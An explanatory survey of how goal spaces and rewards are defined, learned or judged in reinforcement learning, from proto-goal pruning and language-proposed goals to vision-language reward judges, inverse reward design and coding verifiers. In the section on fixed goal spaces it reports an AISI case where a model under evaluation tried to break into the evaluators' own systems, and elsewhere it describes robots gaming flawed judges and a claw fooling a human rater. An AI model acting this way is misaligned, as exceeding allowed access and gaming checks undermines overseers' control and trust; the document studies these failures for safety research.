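In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria and Schaul, 2023), the designer supplies a very large list of *proto-goals*, yes-or-no features of what happens in a single step, and software identifies which of them make good goals. The list can contain many useless entries. In a text-based game, for example, it could have one entry for every word that might appear in the game's messages.

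The software first drops proto-goals that the agent has never observed or apparently can't reach. It then checks whether the agent can control the rest by estimating two values for each. V_seek is the discounted probability of achieving the proto-goal when trying to, and V_avoid is *minus* that probability when trying not to. The software drops a proto-goal g if

average over states s of [ V_seek(s, g) + V_avoid(s, g) ] < τ

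where τ is a small threshold, 0.1 in the larger experiments. If the sun comes out with a probability of 0.3 whatever the agent does, the sum is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and "the sun is shining" goes. If the agent holds a key with a probability of 0.6 when it tries to and 0.05 when it tries not to, the sum is 0.55, and the goal stays. The test also removes goals about a television that shows random noise, which could keep a method that favours rare images busy forever. "The table has moved" would pass, but only if a designer had put it on the list.

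The remaining goals get a score:

u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g)

R(g) is the average task reward the agent received when it achieved g, and N(g) is the number of times it has achieved g. Among goals that never brought a reward, one achieved 4 times scores 0.5 and one achieved 100 times scores 0.1, so the software proposes the first goal five times as often as the second. When the agent succeeds at two goals more than 60% of the time, the software adds their combination, such as reaching the door with the key, as a new proto-goal.

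In the first experiment, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. There were 34 proto-goals: 25 for the taxi's location, 5 for the passenger's and 4 for the destination. The software always dropped the four destination proto-goals, because the taxi can't change the destination. With the others as goals, the agent learned the task faster than ordinary Q-learning.

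A harder test used a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The agent had to push a word into place to create a new way to win, and then touch the right object. It solved the level within 200 million frames. Agent57, which explores with a bonus for novelty, didn't solve it in that time, although it can with up to a billion frames. But Bagaria and Schaul acknowledge that Agent57 needs no engineered list of proto-goals. Their own agent also had to spend part of its training pursuing the game's reward instead of a goal. It did best when it did this 10% of the time, and it never won in the tests if it didn't do it at all.

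A rough list can also contain ambiguous goals. In one game, the agent had to push a boulder into a river to make a bridge, and "water" became a goal. The word appears in the game's messages both when the boulder falls into the river and when the player falls in and sinks, so the agent could achieve this goal by drowning. The software later added a goal combining "boulder" and "water", which requires the boulder to fall in.

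*Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (Akakzia and Sigaud, 2022) describes a simulated arm that faces five blocks and starts with no goals. A goal consists of 30 yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which are above which. Of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) combinations of these facts, only around 75,000 are physically possible. Nobody has to list those, because the software adds a goal whenever an episode ends in a new arrangement. Agents that received target coordinates for each block needed more help. The researchers told them how high a stack could be, began a fifth of their episodes with blocks already stacked, and used learning progress to choose which type of stack to practise. Choosing a good representation by hand thus made it easier for agents to learn the range of possible goals.

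The methods divide the work between engineer and agent as follows:

| Method | Representation | Reward | Range | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIG | Learned image code | Fixed formula applied to the learned code | Learned from past images | Random draws from the prior |
| Skew-Fit (image tasks) | Learned image code | Fixed formula applied to the learned code | Learned from past images | Favours rare states |
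| DISCERN | Learned image vector | Learned similarity | Collection of past images | Random |
| DIAYN | Arbitrary skill numbers | Learned discriminator | Fixed list of skills | Fixed, all skills equally often |
| Proto-goals | Hand-defined features | Fixed, success if the feature is true | Hand-defined list, pruned by experience | Favours new and rewarded goals |
| Akakzia and Sigaud | Hand-defined relations between blocks | Fixed, depends on matching relations | Arrangements the agent has met | Random |

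### Does hand-definition only move?

These methods largely move the engineer's decisions from the goal space to the sensor, the training loss and the notion of similarity. A camera that can't see into a drawer yields no goals about its contents. Nair and colleagues chose the straight-line distance between codes after it beat two alternatives in simulation, where they could measure how far the puck was from its target. DISCERN's reward was designed to depend only on the last image, so the route doesn't affect it. Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately gave DIAYN's discriminator states and not actions, noting that an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. DIAYN's reward therefore doesn't measure force, and neither does the FetchPush reward.

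The proof about equal achieved goals also holds when RIG's encoder replaces the goal mapping φ, so no goal can express a preference between two trajectories that produce the same codes. An engineer can at least read a hand-written φ and see that it omits the glass of water, but has to run an experiment to find out what an encoder omits.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the remaining choices are more general and require less knowledge of the task. RIG used one camera and one formula for reaching, pushing, opening a door and picking up a ball. Hand-defined goals would have required measuring the door's angle and locating the puck. DISCERN used the same learning rule for video games and simulated robots. Proto-goals are less general, since Bagaria and Schaul wrote a new list for each game, but the lists contained no instructions for solving the game.

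The experiments support this reply for simple scenes. In RIG's and Skew-Fit's tasks, a robot arm faced a door, a ball or one or two pucks, and little else could change. Such scenes are much easier to encode than a kitchen. Using knowledge of the task also tended to help, as with DIAYN's centre of mass. For their hardest navigation task, a four-legged robot in a labyrinth, Pong and colleagues used hand-defined x-y coordinates as goals and the distance to them as the reward, to study exploration without the difficulty of images.

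A general measure of success also may not match what a user means by a goal. Warde-Farley and colleagues also trained DISCERN in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person. Someone who gives the agent a picture of a place would probably expect it to go there. The agent learned to bring the wall and the horizon to roughly the same height as in the picture, but not to reach the place or look in the same direction.

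## Goals in words and rewards produced by language models

A goal image, like those DISCERN received, doesn't show which of its details matter. A sentence such as "go to the red door" names the feature that matters and leaves the others unspecified. Sentences can also express relations ("put the apple in the cupboard"), categories ("cook two red ingredients") and events over time ("use the oven for the second time"). An agent can also recombine words to form new goals. If it knows how to grasp a tree and grow a lion, it can set itself the goal of growing a tree before it has seen a tree grow.

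But a sentence, unlike a set of coordinates, has no obvious distance to the current state, so rewarding the agent requires another way to determine whether it has achieved the goal.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE, which controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world. Each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus and a lamp. The hand can grasp objects and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow with food or water, but plants grow only with water. The agent receives no instructions or rewards, and learns as follows:

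1. At the end of each episode, a program that plays the role of a parent describes the outcome in sentences such as "grasp red cat". The agent adds new sentences to its list of goals.
2. The agent trains its own reward function on these descriptions. Sentences that the program produced count as achieved in the final state, and known sentences that it didn't produce count as not achieved.
3. The agent looks for known sentences that differ in one word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so it treats the two verbs as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it then forms the new goal "grow green tree".
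4. It practises known and imagined goals equally often, using the learned reward function to score both.

The describing program never mentioned growing plants. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, as it had with animals. But its reward function also detected growth in plants, so the agent got a reward only for bringing water, and it gradually switched to water.

The agent succeeded 76% of the time on goals that the program had never described when it imagined goals of its own, and 51% of the time when it did not. This gain required a network that processes each object separately with the same parameters. A network that processed the whole scene at once scored 15% with imagination and 17% without. Only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. The agent also attempted some of the impossible ones, which included growing a lamp and feeding furniture.

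People supplied IMAGINE's grammar, the features of each object and the describing program. The program also placed the objects needed for each goal in the scene. Sigaud and colleagues note that IMAGINE learns only simplified sentences built from patterns. Swapping words also can't introduce a new word, so the agent couldn't imagine goals about flowers because the program's descriptions never included the word "flower".

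Suppose someone wants a robot to *put the cup safely on the shelf*. IMAGINE could learn this goal only if the program that describes outcomes used the word "safely". For the program to do that, an engineer would first have to write a test for when the word applies.

### Models that propose goals

A large language model has learned from human writing how people use words like "safely". *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses ChatGPT in place of IMAGINE's describing program, word swaps and reward function. The paper's agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only simulated kitchen. After each episode, ChatGPT reads the transcript and lists up to ten things the agent achieved. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also starts to propose harder goals, each with a plan of two to four steps that the agent has already mastered. It also judges from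 the transcript which goals the agent has reached. For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that ChatGPT judged successful.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple". Some mean the same thing, such as grabbing an object and picking it up. The researchers wrote 69 goals for testing. The agent's stored sequences achieved 98% of these, but the researchers needed a hand-coded program to identify which sequence achieved which goal.

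People labelled 100 transcripts to check ChatGPT's judgements. ChatGPT accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. These errors matter most for difficult goals. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge with these error rates accepts about 9 of the 10 successes and 8 of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the accepted attempts are failures. LMA3's storage rule could make this worse, because a wrongly accepted failure replaces a correct solution if it is shorter.

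The researchers built no goals into the agent, but they wrote the examples in ChatGPT's prompts. Replacing 11 simple example goals with 11 more abstract ones made the agent's goals more varied and more abstract. They also chose a kitchen that was identical in every episode, so the agent could succeed by replaying stored actions.

In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* (2024), a language model writes each goal directly as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal is. In preliminary experiments, more of these goals were learnable than those from an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system that also has a language model write tasks as code.

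A goal space made of sentences can be so large that an agent spends most of its time on goals it cannot achieve. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *MAGELLAN*, using a text world called Little-Zoo. Their main experiment had 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to obtain plants. Only 0.1% of the goals, about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

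MAGELLAN uses a small language model to estimate an agent's learning progress on each goal (the recent change in its success rate), and the agent mostly practises goals where progress is high. The model represents similar sentences in similar ways, so an attempt at one goal also updates the estimates for related goals the agent has never tried. After 500,000 episodes, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goals. No other method did this without an expert grouping the goals beforehand, though an agent given such groups learned faster. MAGELLAN only chooses among goals, and people wrote both the goals and the test of success.

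For the robot with the cup, a model like LMA3's could propose the full sentence, including "safely". But if the transcript records only that the cup is now on the shelf, it will be the same whether the agent set the cup down gently or slammed it down, so "safely" will have no effect on the reward. MAGELLAN wouldn't change this, because it uses the environment's test of success unchanged.

### Models that write reward code

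*LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a task description into a short program. The prompt describes the environment and the task, lists the inputs of the function to be written, and adds technical advice. The model then writes either a function that produces target positions for an existing distance-based reward or the task-specific part of a new reward. Software runs the code on dummy inputs and sends any error messages back to the model for correction. The model also writes a test for its function.

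The researchers tried the first option on 32 tasks for a simulated arm, and 87.5% of the functions passed validation. One task was to arrange three cubes in a right-angled triangle, which countless sets of positions would satisfy. When the arm failed at a task, it was usually because the target was out of reach. Passing validation is weak evidence that a function matches what the user meant, because a model that misinterprets a task may repeat the mistake in its test. People supplied the simulator, the categories of tasks and the general part of the reward, which gives a bonus for lifting an object and a penalty for using many actions.

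*Eureka* (2023) adds trial and error. GPT-4 writes several reward functions, software trains a policy with each, and GPT-4 uses the results to improve the best one. The rewards it found matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac collection of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks in another collection, Dexterity. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so GPT-4 wasn't just imitating people. But people still write the test of success that Eureka uses to compare policies. Because the search selects rewards by this test, it can favor a policy that does badly on anything the test doesn't measure.

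According to Perez and colleagues, their method turns constraints in the description into penalties. For the cup, a model might write:

r = 1 if the cup is within 3 cm of its target, minus 0.5 if it is moving faster than 0.2 m/s

The model has turned "safely" into a speed limit. A person can read this line and object to the number, which would be harder if the reward were a neural network. But the model can use only the inputs it is given, which in one example from Perez and colleagues are the positions of the object and the robot's two fingertips. With those, it could penalise placing the cup near the edge, but not gripping it too hard or knocking over a glass. If the model writes only a target position, the most it can do to reflect "safely" is move the target back from the edge. And if a system like Eureka scores policies only by whether the cup ends up on the shelf, it may discard the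 speed penalty because policies trained without it succeed more often.

### Models that judge success

A *vision-language model* processes images as well as text, so it can judge a video of a robot without access to a simulator's variables. Most robot recordings show successes, but a judge also needs to see failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by reversing hindsight relabelling. They kept the video of a success and replaced its instruction with one the robot had not carried out. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. They then trained a model on about 45,000 examples to score each episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

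They compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. The larger of their two models, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. Accuracy varied widely between robots, and on recordings of one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points.

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical arm with rewards from different sources and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

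| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with the more accurate reward model produced better results. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy also correlated strongly with the success of the policies trained on it (r = 0.83). People still wrote the instruction and the scoring rules, and they scored some of the training data.

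Those rules describe the *final state*, which earns a 5 if it satisfies every requirement and a 4 if it "misses a single minor requirement". A cup that hits the shelf hard but comes to rest upright and undamaged would therefore get a 5. A cup balanced on the edge might get a 4, if the judge counts "safely" as a minor requirement. The judge receives the whole video, but its training does little to make it penalise harm that isn't visible at the end.

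*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on more than a million recordings to estimate a robot's progress at each frame and whether it has succeeded. In recordings of experts, the correct progress is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames counts as 50%. This rule doesn't work for failures, so the judge also learns to pick which of two videos fulfils an instruction better, which lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. If a video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the correct progress is zero throughout. The judge was trained on eight frames per video, so a brief collision could fall between two of them.

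### Errors that training exploits

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off test, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm on an assembly task with a nut, using rewards from a general vision-language model. The rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. In another task, picking up a can and putting it in the right place, the judge wrongly accepted 26.1% of the clips in which the arm had not yet finished. It often counted picking up the can as success. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots also learned to exploit errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is a form of specification gaming where the judge's opinion is the specification.

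Anyone who watched the arm with the nut would notice that it had learned nothing useful. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is easier to miss because the robot really does improve. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with different rewards:

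| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with either learned judge raised the success rate, but it raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by at least as much. The same thing happened on a physical robot. Over 120 trials, the policy before training opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's measure.

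Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. But the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most of the other failures achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that maximises reward while keeping the policy close to where it started:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

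Here r is the score, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. As a rough illustration, suppose that β is 0.5 and that every attempt gets the average score of its kind, which is about 0.18 for failures other than opening the wrong drawer. The formula then multiplies the probability of success by 3.6, that of wrong-drawer failures by 3.4 and that of other failures by 1.4. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common because they score far better than other failures.

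The usual test of a judge, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure, wouldn't have revealed this. Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer (chance is 50%). The many failures that were easy to recognize raised the overall figure and masked the poor result on difficult ones. The correlation found by Lee and colleagues doesn't rule this out either, since they measured only success, and success did rise.

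Robometer makes this mistake despite training on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Those instructions came from other tasks, and a video of someone folding a towel is easy to tell from one of a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Remedies and their results

The cheapest remedy is to reword the judge's instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues have a second model suggest new wordings and test each on clips from a few demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks. Software keeps a new wording if it improves this score:

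share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

In the can task, the share of unfinished attempts that the judge accepted fell from 26.1% to 0, but the share of true successes it accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The score still rose from 0.749 to 1.007 because it gives successes so little weight. A judge that rejected everything would score 1, so the researchers run the search several times to avoid ending up with such a judge.

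The reworded instructions nevertheless improved training. When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 percentage points higher than with the original wording, and about as high as with a hand-written test of success. However, the error rates come from the same demonstrations that the software used to choose the wording, and the only failures in them are successful attempts that were not yet finished. If a person set the cup down gently in every demonstration, nothing would lead the search to add gentleness to the instruction.

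Schroeder and colleagues instead trained a specialized judge, SOLE-R1, which describes in words what has changed at each step before it estimates progress. Its training data include videos that the researchers deliberately corrupted by inserting random movements or reversing part of the footage. They tested it on 40 tasks, with robots that began by moving at random and received no other reward. The robots learned 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 and fewer than 10 with the other judges, which included Robometer and RoboReward. The correct progress values for its simulated training videos were calculated from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal, with weights tuned for each task. Hand-defined distances therefore still shaped the judge, even though it uses only images to score a robot.

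Luo and colleagues propose checking the judge before training by running the untrained policy a few hundred times, sorting the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and comparing the judge's average score for each group. In the drawer task, a wrong-object average above the average for all attempts is a warning sign. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction beforehand. But it covers only kinds of failure that someone has thought of. For the cup, someone would have to add "placed roughly" as a category and watch for it.

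They also corrected the reward itself. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show that drawer as it was at the start. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In a block-stacking task, training with the ordinary Robometer reward had raised the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. With the corrected reward, that share fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

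The same repair would hide some unsafe behaviour. If the robot knocked over a glass while putting the cup on the shelf, the software would stand the glass up again before the judge saw the scene. Luo and colleagues also tried withholding the reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, which would have protected the glass. This failed in the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward.

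## How a fixed goal space relates to specifying what designers want

When an agent reaches its goal but the result still disappoints its designers, the goal space may not have contained a better goal, or someone may have chosen the wrong goal from it. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Two sources of loss

Suppose a FetchPush arm shares its table with a glass of water. The best possible behaviour puts the block in the right place and leaves the glass standing, and the designer values it at 10. No goal mentions the glass. With the best available target the arm delivers the block but knocks the glass over, which is worth 7. The user then picks a target too close to the edge of the table, and the result is worth only 4. The total loss of 6 has two parts:

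best behaviour − chosen goal = (best behaviour − best available goal) + (best available goal − chosen goal)

10 − 4 = (10 − 7) + (7 − 4)

The best available goal falls 3 points short of the best behaviour. This gap is the *space loss*, and only a different goal space could recover it. The chosen goal falls another 3 points below the best available one. The user could have avoided this second gap, the *choice loss*, by picking another target.

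This division is only meant to simplify the explanation. Nobody can quantify behaviour this exactly, and an agent that hasn't properly learned to reach its goals loses further value.

Adding goals to a space can't increase the space loss, provided the agent still handles the old goals as well as before, but it can make the choice loss harder to avoid. Suppose an engineer adds a switch for every object on the table, which the user sets to "keep in place" or "may move". If every switch is right, the behaviour is worth 10, so the space loss falls to zero. But suppose the user gets each switch right 95% of the time, and any mistake brings the value down to 4. With 10 objects, all the switches are right about 60% of the time and the average value is 7.6, slightly better than the 7 that a careful user got without the switches. With 20 objects, they are all right only 36% of the time and the average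 falls to about 6.2, which is worse than having no switches. A default of "keep in place" would help, but whoever picks the default then makes part of the user's choice.

Some methods enlarge the goal space without letting goals refer to anything new. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) starts from a reward with several components, such as progress, speed and energy use. During training, the method multiplies each component's weight by a random number between 0.25 and 4, rescores recorded steps with the new weights, and gives the agent those weights as input. On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the original reward by about 10%, and users could adjust the trained agent's behaviour by changing the weights. A larger goal space can therefore help even a designer who wants only one thing. But changing the weights cannot protect the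 glass if none of the components measures whether it is standing.

### The case for a fixed space as a safeguard

One can defend a fixed goal space on grounds of safety:

1. An engineer wrote the goal mapping, the range and the test of success, so other people can read them.
2. Testers can list the goals, or sample them if there are too many, and watch the agent pursue them before anyone relies on it.
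3. The agent can't add goals of its own.
4. People can therefore find harmful goals and remove them before the agent pursues them.

An agent that invents its own goals gives designers no fixed list of goals. LMA3, for example, generated the goal "waste food". Sigaud and colleagues warn that an agent with no regard for people's needs might be dangerous.

A fixed goal space can be too large to list and still be practical to audit. XLand has billions of goals, but an auditor can check its four relations and the short formula for combining them instead of checking every goal.

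Tests of goal-reaching agents usually record only whether the agent succeeded, so an arm that succeeds by moving the table would pass. A fixed goal space helps because testers who know the goals can replay them while measuring other things, such as the table's position. But this can detect only the harms that testers think to measure.

The list of goals also restricts what an agent aims for but not how it gets there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an example in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its cybersecurity tests give a language model a single preset goal, to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network, and rules about which systems are in scope. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off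 a security alert but did no damage. A closed list of goals therefore provides only part of the protection, even if confining the means is the job of the test environment.

Finally, an agent may have learned to pursue something other than the goals it receives, as the CoinRun agent did. In that case, designers cannot predict what the agent will do from the list of permitted goals.

### The case against

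The opposing argument treats the same fixed list as a liability:

1. Designers can't foresee everything that will matter where the agent works.
2. The reward stays the same whatever happens to the things that the goal mapping leaves out.
3. An agent that maximises this reward will damage those things whenever doing so gets it to the goal sooner.
4. People often discover what they care about only after something has gone wrong, so no list written beforehand contains all of it.
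5. Whatever the list omits therefore goes unprotected, and no agent can learn what people value from a closed list.

People who train commercial models support the claim about late discovery. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) observes that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission, and that such counterexamples are hard to predict.

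A robot arm bolted down inside a fenced factory cell is unlikely to damage things its designer left out of the specification, because damaging them takes time and earns no reward. In a kitchen, the shortest path often runs through something breakable, so a robot may save time by breaking it. The designer could add separate penalties and limits, as researchers in safe reinforcement learning do, but those would also leave things out.

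A goal space that stays fixed during training can still be revised afterwards, and Popov and colleagues got their robot arm to stack bricks through repeated revision. But someone has to notice each fault before it can be fixed, and by then an heirloom may already be broken.

The weakest step is concluding that an agent should form its own goals because a closed list of goals fails. An agent that builds its goal space from camera images may well represent the glass, but nothing in the images shows that the owner wants it upright. If anything, the argument supports learning from people.

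The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the safeguard argument is about which results an agent aims for, while the liability argument is mostly about what it does while pursuing them. Where engineers control the surroundings, as in the factory cell, the agent has little to damage, and a short list of goals that auditors can read is more useful than a flexible one. In a home, the liability argument's premises are largely true, but an owner could still want a closed list of results the robot may aim for and some way for it to learn what to leave alone.

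### Goals learned from people and from consequences

Sigaud and colleagues take child development as their model. Children learn both by free discovery and by instruction, and research on education suggests that they learn best when a tutor guides their play. Children who first explore a toy alone develop their own interest in it. The tutor then draws them towards a particular task, keeps them on course and stops them from giving up. According to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, children gradually take over this guidance, first by talking to themselves aloud and later in silent thought. Goals formed in this way come from the child and the tutor together, rather than from a designer's list.

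Sigaud and colleagues think artificial agents need such learning because many skills are specific to a region or social group. Households differ on what counts as a properly laid table, for instance, and no engineer could write down every version. Sigaud and colleagues also want agents to represent goals in a way that makes sense to the people around them. However, their proposal is a roadmap, supported only by preliminary systems. They also don't specify whom an agent should learn from when members of a household disagree.

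In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) object to rewards that come from a person judging an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover good actions that its judges underrate. They propose *grounded* rewards, which come from measurements of the world. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fitter, or be an exam result for one who wants to learn Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine these signals according to the user's wishes, and would change the combination if the user was unhappy with the outcome.

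This would replace a fixed reward with one that people can correct while the agent is working, which answers part of the liability argument. But someone still has to choose which features to measure. If a fitness programme is damaging the user's knees and nothing measures knee pain, the reward won't change until the user complains.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Children don't take instructions entirely literally. According to Sigaud and colleagues, they consider who is teaching, for whom and why, and infer what the teacher has in mind. In their 2021 survey, none of the agents that set their own goals, including IMAGINE, could do this.

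*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already applied similar reasoning to reward functions. Its robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

Suppose the designer tests a robot in a training world with two equally long routes to a target. One runs entirely over dirt, and the other crosses two squares of grass. The designer wants the robot to avoid grass and move quickly, so the stated reward is −1 per square of grass and −1 per step. The training world has no lava, so the designer never thinks of it and gives it a weight of 0.

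The robot then considers what the designer might really want. The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training world:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the true value, to the designer, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training. β expresses how good the robot believes the designer is at choosing rewards. Suppose β is 1 and the designer could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. If the designer really dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 0 and the grass route −2 (both routes have the same number of steps, so these cancel). Such a designer would write the stated reward with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A designer who secretly liked grass would write it with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12. If the robot begins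 with four equally likely possibilities, it ends up with these beliefs:

| True weight of grass | True weight of lava | Probability of writing the stated reward | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.88 | 32% |
| −1 | −10 | 0.88 | 32% |
| −1 | +10 | 0.88 | 32% |
| +1 | 0 | 0.12 | 4% |

The stated reward is good evidence of what the designer wants the agent to do about grass, but it provides no evidence about lava, because in a world without lava every weight for it would have led to the same behaviour.

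Suppose a robot can take a 4-step route that crosses one square of lava or a 7-step route that goes around it. Under the stated reward the routes score −4 and −7, so a robot that maximises this reward crosses the lava. A robot that maximised the average over the possible rewards would do the same, because the possible lava weights of −10 and +10 cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by the worst reward that is still plausible. The lava route then scores −14 and the detour −7, so the robot takes the detour.

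In the simulated grid world, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that optimised the reward as written, even when the designer had no feature for lava and the robot received 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as "target", and the robot could then no longer detect that the terrain was new. A hand-defined goal mapping discards information in the same way.

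Inverse reward design could make the arm in FetchPush careful with the table. If the table stood still in every situation the designer considered, the arm should be as uncertain about the reward for moving it as the robot is about the reward for lava. But this works only if the table's position is among the arm's inputs, because otherwise none of the possible rewards can depend on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the possible rewards include a good approximation of the true one. The possible rewards they used were all weighted sums of features. Judging by the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also assumes the robot knows which rewards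 the designer chose from and what behaviour the stated reward produces.

### Preferences and assistance

*Learning from human preferences* doesn't require anyone to write a reward. A person compares two recordings of the agent and picks the better one, and software fits a reward function R to many such choices, usually with this formula:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If, nine times out of ten, people prefer the recording in which the glass stays upright, that recording's reward must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The designer doesn't need to have thought of the glass beforehand, as long as the person comparing the recordings notices it and the reward function's inputs show it. If those inputs are only the block's coordinates, the two recordings may look identical to the software, and it will treat the person's choice as noise. The person's view can be just as limited.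 Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but only hovered in front of it, which fooled the human judge.

People also give feedback without being asked to compare anything. *The Verification Horizon* used a language model to classify engineers' replies to a coding assistant in more than 500,000 rounds of conversation. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback improved the assistant on five internal tests, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The higher rate of disapproval fits the idea that people discover their requirements through failures. It also means that evidence of a missing requirement tends to arrive after the omission has caused harm.

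In an *assistance game*, uncertainty about the reward is part of the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a person and a robot who share a reward that only the person knows. The robot does well only by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

Suppose the robot could save time by pushing the block through the spot where the glass stands. This is worth 3 if the owner doesn't care about the glass and −10 if the owner does. Going round is worth 0, and asking the owner first subtracts 1. If the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, pushing through is worth −3.5 on average. Asking is worth 0.5, because the robot gains 3 half of the time and goes round otherwise, minus 1 for asking, so it asks. If it assigns a 90% probability to the owner caring, asking is worth −0.7, so it goes round without asking.

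The robot asks only because "the owner cares about the glass" is one of the possibilities it considers. Without a feature for the glass, it would push through without asking. Assistance games also need a model of how people's actions reveal what they want, and a robot with a poor model may draw the wrong conclusion when, for example, its owner is too busy to object.

All these methods mainly reduce the choice loss, because they make picking exactly the right objective less important. They reduce the space loss only as far as the features allow. Rich inputs such as camera images help reduce it further, but they make the reward harder to read and audit.

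### Language models and automatic checkers

Developers of large language models now face a similar problem. They train models by reinforcement learning on large sets of tasks, each with an automatic verifier that determines whether an answer earns a reward. The verifier may compare the final number with a known answer in mathematics, and it usually runs a set of tests in programming.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how its developers make programming tasks from real software projects. They take a change that fixed a known bug, separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and restore the bug. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. The model then receives a description of the bug and earns a reward if its repair passes the tests.

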